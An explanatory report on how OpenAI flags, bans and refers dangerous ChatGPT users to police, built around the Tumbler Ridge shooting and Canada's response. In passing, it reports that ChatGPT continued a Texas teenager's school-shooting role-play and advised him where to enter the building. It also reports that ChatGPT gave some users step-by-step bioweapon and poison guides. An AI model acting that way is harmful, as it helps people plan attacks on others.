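# What AI companies tell governments about when they report dangerous users, and why they hold back

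## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the question of when to tell the police

Companies that run AI chatbots check users' messages for signs of violence, and some of what they find is serious enough to consider calling the police. A company's escalation threshold is the point at which it stops handling a dangerous case internally and tells an outside authority. In February 2026, the Canadian government faced the question of where that threshold should be, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in northern British Columbia. Ten days after the shooting, the public learned that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had banned an account belonging to the shooter the previous June but had not told the police.

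### The sequence of events

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later told the Canadian government the month of the ban but not the day. Press reports differ on whether the shooting came seven or eight months after the ban, and either could be right.

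Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after the ban. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, as O'Leary acknowledged. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on material from her chat history and describes conversations about firearms from June 2025 to February 2026.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Nine people died, including her. After the shootings, OpenAI did contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, which was investigating the killings. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reported that an RCMP staff sergeant had confirmed this.

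News of the June ban broke on Friday 20 February. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) is time-stamped half past midnight on the 21st in Coordinated Universal Time, which was still Friday afternoon in British Columbia. Mother Jones counts eleven days from the shooting to the revelation, but there were ten.

The federal government reacted over the weekend. Reuters' *Canada summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after school shooting* (2026) quotes Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, telling reporters on Monday 23 February that he had summoned OpenAI's senior safety team to Ottawa. They met on Tuesday 24 February. Solomon brought the ministers of justice, public safety and culture, and OpenAI sent its head of policy, Chan Park, and six others, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to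 alert police* (2026). The ministers left disappointed. On Thursday 26 February O’Leary wrote to Solomon, promising a set of changes and admitting that, under its current criteria, OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Solomon by video on Wednesday 4 March. The Canadian Press' *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology* (2026) gives the minister's account of the call. Altman apologized seven weeks later in an open letter to the town, dated 23 April and made public the next day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports.

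Some later accounts could mislead readers about the date of the shooting by a month. Geist (2026) wrote in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the shooter killed eight people "earlier this month", but the column is dated March on his website. The phrase was presumably correct when he wrote it to introduce a newspaper opinion piece. The shooting cannot have happened in March, because O'Leary's letter of 26 February already discusses it. The same letter mentions "Tuesday's meeting", which dates the Ottawa meeting to 24 February.

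Victims' families, the province and the local school district have since sued OpenAI, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police*. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations with only narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

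### Flags, bans, referrals and requests

A flag is an automated signal that a conversation or account may break the rules or indicate danger, but a flag alone shows very little about the user. In human review, people at the company read what the software has flagged. O'Leary said the review of the June account had to settle whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a report to law enforcement.

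A breach of OpenAI's policies is enough for a ban, which closes the account and informs nobody outside the company. OpenAI requires more for a referral, which is a report to the police that it makes without being asked. Its stated standard, as worded in The Republic, is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. A user who writes lurid fiction about a massacre may breach the policies without posing a risk that is either imminent or credible.

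OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account but did not refer it to the police. Such cases are bound to arise when a company bans users for breaking its rules but refers them only if they seem dangerous. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. The shooting raised the question of how much stricter the standard for a referral should be than the standard for a ban.

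Press coverage has not kept these steps distinct. The Global News headline *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* uses "flagged" to mean "referred." OpenAI's software flagged the shooter in June 2025, and the company acted on the flag but did not refer her to police.

In a government data request, by contrast, an authority approaches the company and asks for or demands information about a user. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said on 21 February that police were pursuing orders to preserve evidence held by social media and AI companies (The Canadian Press, *Allegations of info before Tumbler Ridge shootings 'disturbing'*, 2026). A preservation order only stops a company from deleting data, but it resembles a data request because the police take the first step.

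Whether the company or the police make the first contact matters a good deal for prevention, because police can only request data about someone they already have reason to ask about. The Wall Street Journal reported that the local police knew Van Rootselaar, having visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. But they could not have learned from that history that she was describing gun violence to a chatbot, and only OpenAI was in a position to tell them. Nobody can know whether the police would have acted on a referral in June 2025, or whether acting would have prevented the shooting.

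AI companies also use "threshold" to mean different things. One is the setting in the flagging software that determines how suspicious a conversation must look before a person reads it. O'Leary's letter includes a promise to reassess those settings periodically. Lowering them would send more conversations to reviewers but would not necessarily lead to more reports to the police.

Capability thresholds are even less like escalation thresholds, because they concern models rather than particular users. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers set these thresholds out in documents called frontier safety frameworks and test their models to find out whether they have crossed them. An escalation threshold concerns what one person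 seems likely to do, judged by what that person has typed. Someone may describe a plan to attack a school to a model with no dangerous ability worth measuring, while millions of people may use a highly dangerous model harmlessly. A company that publishes even a careful frontier safety framework has therefore not told a government when it would call the police.

### Reporting a person, explaining a rule, showing its results

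Much of the anger in Ottawa was about one person, Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI had held worrying information that the police did not get until eight people were dead. When Solomon called the company in, however, he asked it to explain its safety protocols (its rules for detecting, reviewing, banning and referring users) and its threshold for escalating potential threats (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that after the meeting he was disappointed the company had presented "no substantial new safety measures" and said AI companies should escalate credible warning signs in a timely way. Within two days, the minister had wanted the company to explain its rule, change it, and report more people under it, and a company can meet one of these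 demands without meeting the others.

When an AI company reports a user to the police, it gives the user's name and some private conversations to officers who can go to that person's home. A mistake harms either the user, if the report was unwarranted, or the people the company failed to protect by not reporting.

A company can give a minister its written criteria for reporting users to the police, including who applies them and who may overrule the reviewers, without disclosing any user's conversations. The preference in Geist's title, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, makes sense only because a government can press a company to be open about its rules without pressing it to report more of its users.

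The company can show how it applies the rule only with evidence of outcomes. Some of that evidence could be statistics, such as how many accounts it flagged, reviewed, banned and referred to the police in a year, and how many referrals were false alarms, meaning the person was not going to harm anyone. These figures need not identify anybody. The full record of a single case shows far more about how reviewers reason, but it exposes a user's conversations, which is partly why the chat logs became a point of dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

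If OpenAI had referred Van Rootselaar to the RCMP in June 2025, the police would have known about her, but Solomon still wouldn't have known where the company drew its line. Ministers would have known the rule if OpenAI had published the words "imminent and credible risk" well before that June, but the outcome could have been the same, because the company's leaders were applying that rule when they decided against a referral.

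Knowing the rule would not have let outsiders predict the decision, either. People inside OpenAI read the same conversations and disagreed about whether they pointed to real violence. A standard like "credible" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it, so the written rule can look reassuring while the company reports too few users or too many. Even someone who thinks the rule is right therefore has reason to ask to see the results.

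By early March 2026 the Canadian government had a little information on each count. The RCMP had received information about both accounts after the shooting. Ministers had the stated standard and an assurance that the criteria had become more flexible "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when they had changed but got no answer. The government had almost no information about results. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported that OpenAI had not shared the contents of the conversations with the government. Solomon said he had yet to see a detailed plan for putting the promises into practice. At the 4 March meeting Altman agreed to provide a report on the systems OpenAI was developing to identify high-risk offenders, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). A description of new systems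 would further explain the rule and how OpenAI applies it, but would not show how often the company had got such cases right.

### An expectation without a law behind it

No Canadian law required OpenAI to refer Van Rootselaar to the police or to explain its escalation threshold to ministers. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they identified on their platforms, and that the federal government had not introduced one. This is a news outlet's summary, not a legal opinion, but the politicians' behaviour supports it.

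Solomon's "summons" appears to have been a request rather than a legal order. Global News described the meeting as held at his request, and O’Leary thanked him for "convening" it. The request was backed by the prospect of legislation. Castanet's *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?* quotes Sean Fraser, the justice minister, as saying that if changes were not forthcoming "very quickly, the government is going to be making changes". He would have had less need to threaten a new duty if there had already been one to enforce. Eby called for a single national threshold for reporting flagged users, which also implies that Canada lacked one.

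Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols in the wake of the Tumbler Ridge*, reported on 26 February that ministers were drafting bills on privacy and online harms but had not decided whether these would cover chatbots. Eby told reporters the same day that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor on the government's expert panel for online safety, argued that threatening regulation to get companies to regulate themselves was "the wrong approach" and that regulation was needed to make them comply.

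The expectation that OpenAI would explain itself was therefore political. The company could have stayed away from Ottawa, but the government would then have been less receptive to its interests in the next bill. Its statements to the ministers were voluntary disclosure, which is information that a company has no legal duty to give and can stop giving.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner later made a demand with legal force. The commissioner had first asked OpenAI in February for information about its "policies, practices, and the specific interactions" that its applications had with the shooter, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company did not comply. In June the commissioner's office opened an investigation into ChatGPT's use of personal information, and in September it issued an order. By the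 end of October, OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. If the court upholds it, OpenAI will have to answer one regulator about one case, but will still be free to decide what it tells any other government about its threshold for reporting users to the police.

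## How a flagged conversation becomes a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a post dated 28 April 2026, is the fullest public description of how an AI company gets from flagging a conversation to calling the police. Dupré pointed out in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI published it while reporters were asking the company about seven new lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge families, and that the post does not mention the shooting. The post sets out the order of the steps but gives no figures or time limits. Several known cases show what can happen at each step.

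### Detection

OpenAI runs its detection systems over what users type and how they behave. It has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, far too many for staff to read everything they write, so software checks first. OpenAI names four kinds of tool. A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, such as threats of violence. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering, which lets it compare a long conversation with a written policy. Hash matching reduces a file to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known prohibited files. A blocklist is a list of terms, web addresses or other items that the company has already decided to block.

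Hash matching and blocklists can only catch what somebody has seen before. A teenager describing a shooting in her own words won't match anything already recorded, so catching her probably depends on the classifiers and reasoning models. These give graded scores, so what they catch depends on where the threshold is set. A high threshold misses users who write indirectly, while a low one flags more conversations from thriller writers than reviewers have time to read carefully.

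Danger is also harder to spot when it builds up slowly. OpenAI acknowledges that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern, within one conversation or across several. In an October 2025 report on scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, the company wrote that it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. In those cases, investigators follow whole networks. A lone user leaves a much smaller pattern to find, and using a second account divides that pattern between the two accounts.

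The software may also attach a category to the flag. According to Michigan Public (2026), one Tumbler Ridge complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning"; Claims Journal (2026) quotes the phrase as ending in "attack planning". If either version is right, the software had categorized her conversations as planning before anyone at OpenAI read them. The category alone would not show that she was planning a real attack, because the software might well apply it to a short story about planning one.

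ChatGPT's refusal of a violent request does not by itself alert anyone. OpenAI announced further automatic steps on 30 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. It also plans to notify parents if it pauses a teenager's account for this reason. Parents who have linked their account to their child's already get notices about breaches of the rules on violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Some warnings will therefore reach a parent but not the police.

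### Review

Trained staff then read the flagged material, along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour. They can dismiss the case, treat it as a breach of the rules, send it up for more detailed review, or "deprioritize" it as low risk. A deprioritized case may still be open, but OpenAI gives no deadline for returning to it, and it can become urgent without anyone noticing while it waits.

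Reviewers can usually tell from the text whether a user broke the rules. Predicting whether a stranger might hurt somebody is harder, because much of the evidence that would help is outside the chat. For example, a reviewer could not have known from OpenAI's records alone that the police had once removed guns from Van Rootselaar's home.

In August 2025 OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies", with the authority to ban accounts, according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. Knowing the usage policies helps a reviewer recognise a breach, but judging whether a person who writes about killing is likely to kill takes a different skill. OpenAI has since brought in mental health and behavioural experts for "difficult cases", but they can only help if an earlier reviewer has recognised a case as difficult.

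In the same August post, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A reviewer therefore also has to decide whom the user is likely to hurt, which is difficult when someone talks about killing another person and then himself.

### The ban

When reviewers find what OpenAI calls a "bannable offense", the company aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI writes that most enforcement, including bans for violence, happens "directly between OpenAI and the user", so most banned users are not referred to police.

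A quick ban makes the referral decision harder because it stops the conversation at the first clear breach. Someone planning an attack may break the rules months before choosing a date. Reviewers then have to use a record their company has cut short to judge whether violence is imminent. O'Leary wrote that the June 2025 decision was based on "what we could see at that time".

OpenAI could keep monitoring a worrying user instead of banning them, but it would then be serving someone it suspects of planning a murder. Otherwise, it has to refer people to the police on weaker evidence or accept that after a ban it will sometimes fail to see that a person is becoming more dangerous.

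A banned user may also return with a new account. OpenAI's system for recognising repeat offenders missed Van Rootselaar's second account, and Dupré adds that the company's customer service has encouraged users to open new accounts after a deactivation. If the system fails to connect the two accounts, reviewers of the second don't see the alarming history of the first.

### Investigation and referral

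OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for a limited subset of cases, those with "indicators of potentially serious, real-world harm". Staff assess the level of risk using "structured criteria". The phrase suggests a fixed list of questions or a scoring scheme, but the post does not include the criteria. If staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies law enforcement.

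Before a case reaches the police, software has to flag the conversation, a reviewer has to escalate it to investigators, and the investigators have to decide that it warrants a referral. Each step has its own threshold, as does the decision to ban a user, and changing one doesn't change the others. Loosening the test for a referral doesn't affect a conversation that the software never flagged or that a reviewer dismissed.

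OpenAI is vague about who makes the final decision. In the August 2025 post, "human reviewers" determined whether a case involved an imminent threat, but the April 2026 post uses "we" instead. Van Rootselaar's case went up to the company's leaders, and accounts differ on what the reviewers had advised. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees examined the messages and that some doubted the case met the legal and internal standards for a referral.

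The families' lawyers describe much more agreement. One lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK, alleges that about 12 employees concluded there was "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended telling the police. Later complaints say OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team made the recommendation, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled the recommendation, and that Lehane and Altman approve referral decisions.

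These allegations come from people suing the company, who have good reason to present the reviewers as unanimous. The Journal's account, in which staff disagreed, seems more likely given that a dozen people were reading ambiguous messages. But in both accounts people above the reviewers made the decision, which readers couldn't tell from OpenAI's posts. If the allegation about global affairs is true, the people who decided whether to call the police were also responsible for the company's image.

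Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and that she did not know about the threats. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) follows the case through the arrest warrant. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, human reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. About six days before the arrest, the FBI passed the records to the Palm Beach County sheriff, and detectives compared them with texts Zhou had sent the woman.

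The sheriff's office received about two months of Zhou's messages but not necessarily all of ChatGPT's replies, according to Teknofilo's *OpenAI alertó al FBI tras detectar un posible intento de asesinato*. In Brazil, the lawyer for a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son has complained that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Without the replies, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a user came up with a violent scenario or went along with one the chatbot had offered.

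The Brazilian referral also went first to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Each handover takes time, and a warning can stall after OpenAI has sent it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, appears to follow a similar sequence of flag, human review and report to the police, based on the Florida case in Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*.

### Target, means and timing

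The public wording of OpenAI's referral test has changed only slightly. In August 2025 the company said it "may" refer a case to police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By February 2026 the risk had to be credible as well as imminent. By April OpenAI had dropped the words "serious physical" and "may".

The larger change was in the evidence that reviewers accept. O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of planned violence but may still pose a risk. The change would make little sense if reviewers had not been giving those three details a great deal of weight. They may have required all three, but OpenAI has not published the old criteria.

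Zhou would have met either test. He wrote that by the end of the month he would wait with flowers for a woman in her gym's car park and shoot her if she refused to take him back. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*), though his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. A user can supply every item on the list and still be wrong or lying about one of them. Zhou pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

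In an invented case, a man tells ChatGPT over two weeks that people will finally notice him when he is done, asks how earlier attackers got through locked doors, and mentions that his uncle keeps a rifle. He doesn't name a victim, a building or a day. The software flags him, and a reviewer decides that he has broken the rules.

Under the old test, a reviewer would look for a target, means and timing, and would find only the means, if the uncle's rifle counts. Without a date, the threat is hard to call imminent, so OpenAI would probably ban the man without telling anyone.

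Under the new test, the lack of a specific victim and date no longer rules out a referral. The reviewer has to consider that the man moved from resentment to practical questions, that he may be able to get a gun, and that his messages got worse over two weeks. A behavioural expert might think he is preparing to act, and OpenAI might then call the police. It might also decide not to, especially if he had said at the start that he was writing a screenplay.

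This flexibility means that reviewers often disagree about cases where a checklist would usually lead them to the same answer. Users also find it harder to know what could get them reported to the police, and more of the reports are likely to be false alarms.

OpenAI's test still uses the word "imminent," which does not fit the Tumbler Ridge case well. Van Rootselaar described gun violence in June and attacked in February, so the attack was not imminent in June in the ordinary sense. Yet OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, so either it now uses "imminent" very loosely or it is judging the account with hindsight. O'Leary's phrase "with the benefit of our continued learnings" is consistent with both explanations. Signs of danger are much easier to see in someone's messages after that person has killed eight people. The conversations that a judge ordered released in December should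 help outsiders assess whether the new test would have led OpenAI to refer her account.

OpenAI did not promise to review old bans under its new criteria, either in O'Leary's letter of 26 February or in the April post. O'Leary's assurance covers Van Rootselaar's account only "if it were discovered today". OpenAI had banned the account in June under the stricter test. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which probably puts it before the shooting. If staff had rechecked earlier bans for violence against the new criteria, they might have found Van Rootselaar in time to warn the police.

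### The dispute inside OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's staff had argued about the referral test well before the shooting. Its account, which Mint summarises, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In the summer of 2025, employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to work out referral criteria, using about ten cases as examples.

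At the time, OpenAI was referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Investigations staff wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the lawyers argued for more user privacy, reportedly echoing what Altman had said inside the company. OpenAI has since moved much closer to the investigators' position, if its figure of over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is counted in the same way.

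Two of the cases concerned school shootings. OpenAI had contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be using ChatGPT to plan one. It did not report a teenager in Texas who would come home from school and ask ChatGPT to act out a scenario in which he shot his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. ChatGPT reportedly continued the scenario for hours and advised him on where to enter the building. Employees debated reporting him, and the company's leaders decided against it.

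The Texas case looks strong on target and means. The student had a particular school and particular people in mind, and he had at least held a gun. But the published account gives no date for an attack, and he presented the whole thing as fantasy. Under a strict test, either of those could have been enough to stop a referral. The leaders may have seen a difference between planning an attack and role-playing one. But a person can rehearse an attack and call it a game, so that difference is hard to rely on when the case includes a map of a real school and a photograph with a gun.

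The employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by the Texas teenager since then. This is only weak evidence that the leaders decided correctly. Most people who alarm a reviewer will never attack anyone, so we would expect a single year without violence whether the rule was good or bad. It also doesn't show whether what OpenAI knew at the time would have justified a police visit.

The account is slanted. Its sources complain that OpenAI routinely fails to report dangerous users, and people who lost an argument at work have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who won it. OpenAI responded by repeating the concern about needless police visits that it had raised over Tumbler Ridge, and said it had since strengthened its procedures. It did not explain why the Tennessee and Texas cases had different outcomes.

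### Users who asked about pathogens and poisons

A Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July 2026, covered a group of users whom the referral test fits even less well. Since the previous summer, hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts and reported none of the users to the authorities.

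IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* attributes the point about the police, again, to unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests that could help someone harm people, and restated its referral test. The company had no general legal duty to report these users.

Someone who asks for a poison recipe is asking about means, and may never mention a target or a date. Under the old test, that would normally have led to a ban rather than a referral. The newer, more flexible criteria were in force for at least the last five months of the period, but the reporting still describes no referral. Reviewers may have looked hard at each user and found nobody who seemed likely to act, or they may have treated the requests as misuse of the product and never seriously considered the police; the published accounts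 are compatible with both explanations.

There is a good argument for a lower bar in these cases. Asking whether the danger is imminent makes sense for someone with a loaded gun, who can act tonight. But someone who wants to spread a disease needs materials, equipment and probably weeks of work. They may ask the chatbot for help at the very beginning and have no more questions by the time an attack is imminent, so a company that waits until then could miss the only warning it gets. Such an attack could also kill far more people, which would justify acting on a smaller probability.

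However, a request for a recipe is poor evidence of intent. Students, novelists and people curious to see whether the chatbot will answer may type much the same thing as a poisoner. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. A company that reported every such user would refer many harmless people to the police. It could instead report only those who also show other warning signs, such as a grudge, an attempt to buy ingredients, or repeated efforts to get around a refusal.

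A ban also does less here than it does for violent talk. It stops the user from asking again on that account, but anyone who already has a usable guide keeps it. The Decoder reports that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, and that the company lowered the rating that autumn. The rating gave OpenAI a reason to take these conversations seriously, but the decision to report a user still depended on a test designed around imminent violence.

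## What governments have asked and what they were told

OpenAI published its description of the referral process at the end of April 2026, two months after Canadian ministers called its safety team to Ottawa to explain it in person. In between, the company met with the government, sent it a letter and joined a video call. The politicians did not all want the same thing, which helps explain why they were dissatisfied with answers that OpenAI probably thought were substantial.

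### The ministers' demands

Solomon raised concerns about escalation practices with OpenAI and other platforms, according to The Gentle Light's *Federal AI minister raises concerns about OpenAI safety protocols*. He then called in OpenAI's senior staff and began by asking them to explain the company's protocols to officials, a request the company could meet by describing what it already does.

After the meeting on 24 February, Solomon complained that OpenAI had brought nothing new. It had not presented "substantial new safety protocols", in the words Geist quotes, and he told BetaKit that the ministers had left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes". OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria months earlier, but the ministers wanted to hear what it would do because of Tumbler Ridge. The company seems to have mentioned the earlier change before sending its letter of 26 February, because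 Global News was already asking about the timing of the change on the Wednesday. In the letter, O'Leary partly conceded the ministers' point. She mentioned the earlier changes, then wrote that the meeting had shown that "Canadians expect continued concrete action".

Solomon also told reporters that "of course a failure" had occurred when OpenAI did not alert the police (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). He was judging the outcome. OpenAI had not shown the government the conversations, so he could not tell whether its staff had misapplied a reasonable rule or correctly applied a bad one. The first problem would call for better reviewers, and the second for a new rule.

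Fraser, the justice minister, wanted OpenAI to change its approach quickly and threatened legislation if it did not. He did not say publicly which changes would be enough. Solomon said on the Wednesday that he would give the company a chance to update him before ministers turned to legislation. A company under that pressure has an incentive to offer whatever changes it can make soonest, whether or not they would have helped in June 2025.

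Eby asked for a national minimum standard for reporting, so that companies would no longer set their own thresholds. He objected that companies that do so face "no apparent consequences" for missing them, and called the promises in the letter "cold comfort" for the people of Tumbler Ridge. His government had its own reason to feel misled. His office told Global News that OpenAI officials met a B.C. government representative the day after the shooting, in a previously arranged meeting, to discuss opening a Canadian office. The public learned about the banned account nine days later.

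Eby objected to OpenAI choosing the reporting threshold at all, so no explanation from the company could satisfy his demand. But a legal minimum would have the same difficulty with words like "credible", and company reviewers would still apply it. Anyone drafting such a minimum would want to know how many people the existing rule catches and how often it is wrong.

Geist proposed first requiring companies to disclose the standards they use to escalate cases and to publish yearly totals of their reports to the police. If the standards looked too strict, the government could work on uniform ones. He also argued that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. That seems a fair test, but a government can apply it only if it has both the written process and a record of what the staff did.

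### Nine questions for the letter of 26 February

The politicians' complaints, Geist's proposal and the known facts of the case together point to nine things a government would need to know, though no minister published a list of questions. The table compares these nine things with the contents of the letter.

| What a government would need to know | What the letter contains |
|---|---|
| The wording of the rule | "Imminent and credible risk", with criteria flexible enough to cover users who do not discuss target, means and timing. The criteria themselves are absent. |
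| Who applies it, and who can overrule them | Human review, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. Nothing on who makes the final decision. |
| How fast | Canadian police will get information "expeditiously" once OpenAI makes a referral. No time limit. |
| The detector's settings | A promise to assess the thresholds "periodically". No settings and no interval. |
| Counts of flags, bans and referrals by country | None. |
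| Errors found later | The June 2025 account, which OpenAI would now refer. No error rate. |
| Police contacts | A promise of direct points of contact in Canada. |
| Repeat accounts | An admission that the detection system missed the shooter's second account, and a promise to improve it. |
| Dated commitments | None, although the letter calls its commitments "immediate". |

When O'Leary explained the June 2025 decision, she wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", but when she described the current criteria, she wrote of an imminent and credible "risk". A reviewer looking for planning will want to see steps towards an attack, whereas risk is a prediction about the user, who can be frightening without having a plan. If OpenAI did change its test from planning to risk, that would explain how the same account could fail the old test and pass the new one. The difference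 may only be loose drafting, however. The rule OpenAI published in between, which CP24 (2026) quotes, used a third word, "threat".

The letter's omission about who decides is more serious. O'Leary wrote that the account went to human review and that "we did not identify" planning that met the threshold. A minister who read only the letter would conclude that reviewers had found too little to report. He would not learn that management had turned down staff who wanted to call the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* had relayed this from The Wall Street Journal days before. If the disagreement was between staff and their superiors, better criteria for reviewers might not have changed the outcome.

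NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports that OpenAI denies the September lawsuits' claim that its global affairs team blocked a report to the police. British Columbia has since filed its own suit in a California court, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province is trying to establish who made the decision and against whose advice.

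O'Leary came closest to promising numbers when she wrote that further work on the criteria would include "continuing to analyze" how OpenAI assesses risk "and transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". This could mean either that OpenAI would be transparent about its referrals or that it would analyse transparency.

Eight months later the company disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. Solomon therefore cannot tell from that figure how many of the referrals concerned Canadians.

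At that pace OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, against the 15 to 30 that the Journal reported for the period before the shooting. The increase could come from looser criteria, more sensitive software, more users, or more users who talk about violence. Figures for flags and bans would help separate these explanations. If flags had stayed level while referrals rose thirtyfold, for example, the change would be in how staff judge cases. OpenAI has promised a first safety report for early 2027, but it will cover only the second half of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Unless the company adds older figures, nobody outside will be able to compare referrals under the old and new criteria.

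Errors are harder to count than referrals. OpenAI usually learns that it missed someone when that person attacks, and it learns of a false alarm only if the police tell it what they found. An accurate error rate would therefore also require governments to report back, which none of the Canadian demands included.

They also did not address how well the police use what they already know, which a table of OpenAI's mistakes would not show. Jones and Acharya (2026), in *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*, note that the police took guns from Van Rootselaar's home and later returned them, and that crime experts thought the authorities might have missed chances too.

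The direct police contact is the clearest promise in the letter, and O'Leary credited the ministers with asking for it. It would not have helped in June 2025, because OpenAI had decided against a referral. It could well help in other cases by letting OpenAI send a warning about a Canadian directly to Canadian police, rather than through the FBI, the route the Brazilian referral took.

O'Leary admitted that OpenAI's system for detecting repeat accounts had missed Van Rootselaar's second account, but she did not explain why it failed, when the account was opened or whether the software had flagged anything on it. A government could not tell from this whether such failures are rare or most banned users return unnoticed.

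The missing dates affect all the other rows of the table. If a promise has no date, OpenAI cannot be late in keeping it, and a minister who wants to know whether it has been kept has to ask the company.

### The review of old cases

Before the shooting, OpenAI had probably loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police, apparently without rechecking the accounts it had banned under the stricter ones. Other banned accounts may have met the new criteria, as Van Rootselaar's did. Some of the other people OpenAI had banned but not reported might be as dangerous as she was, and it would have no reason to look at them again unless they triggered a new flag.

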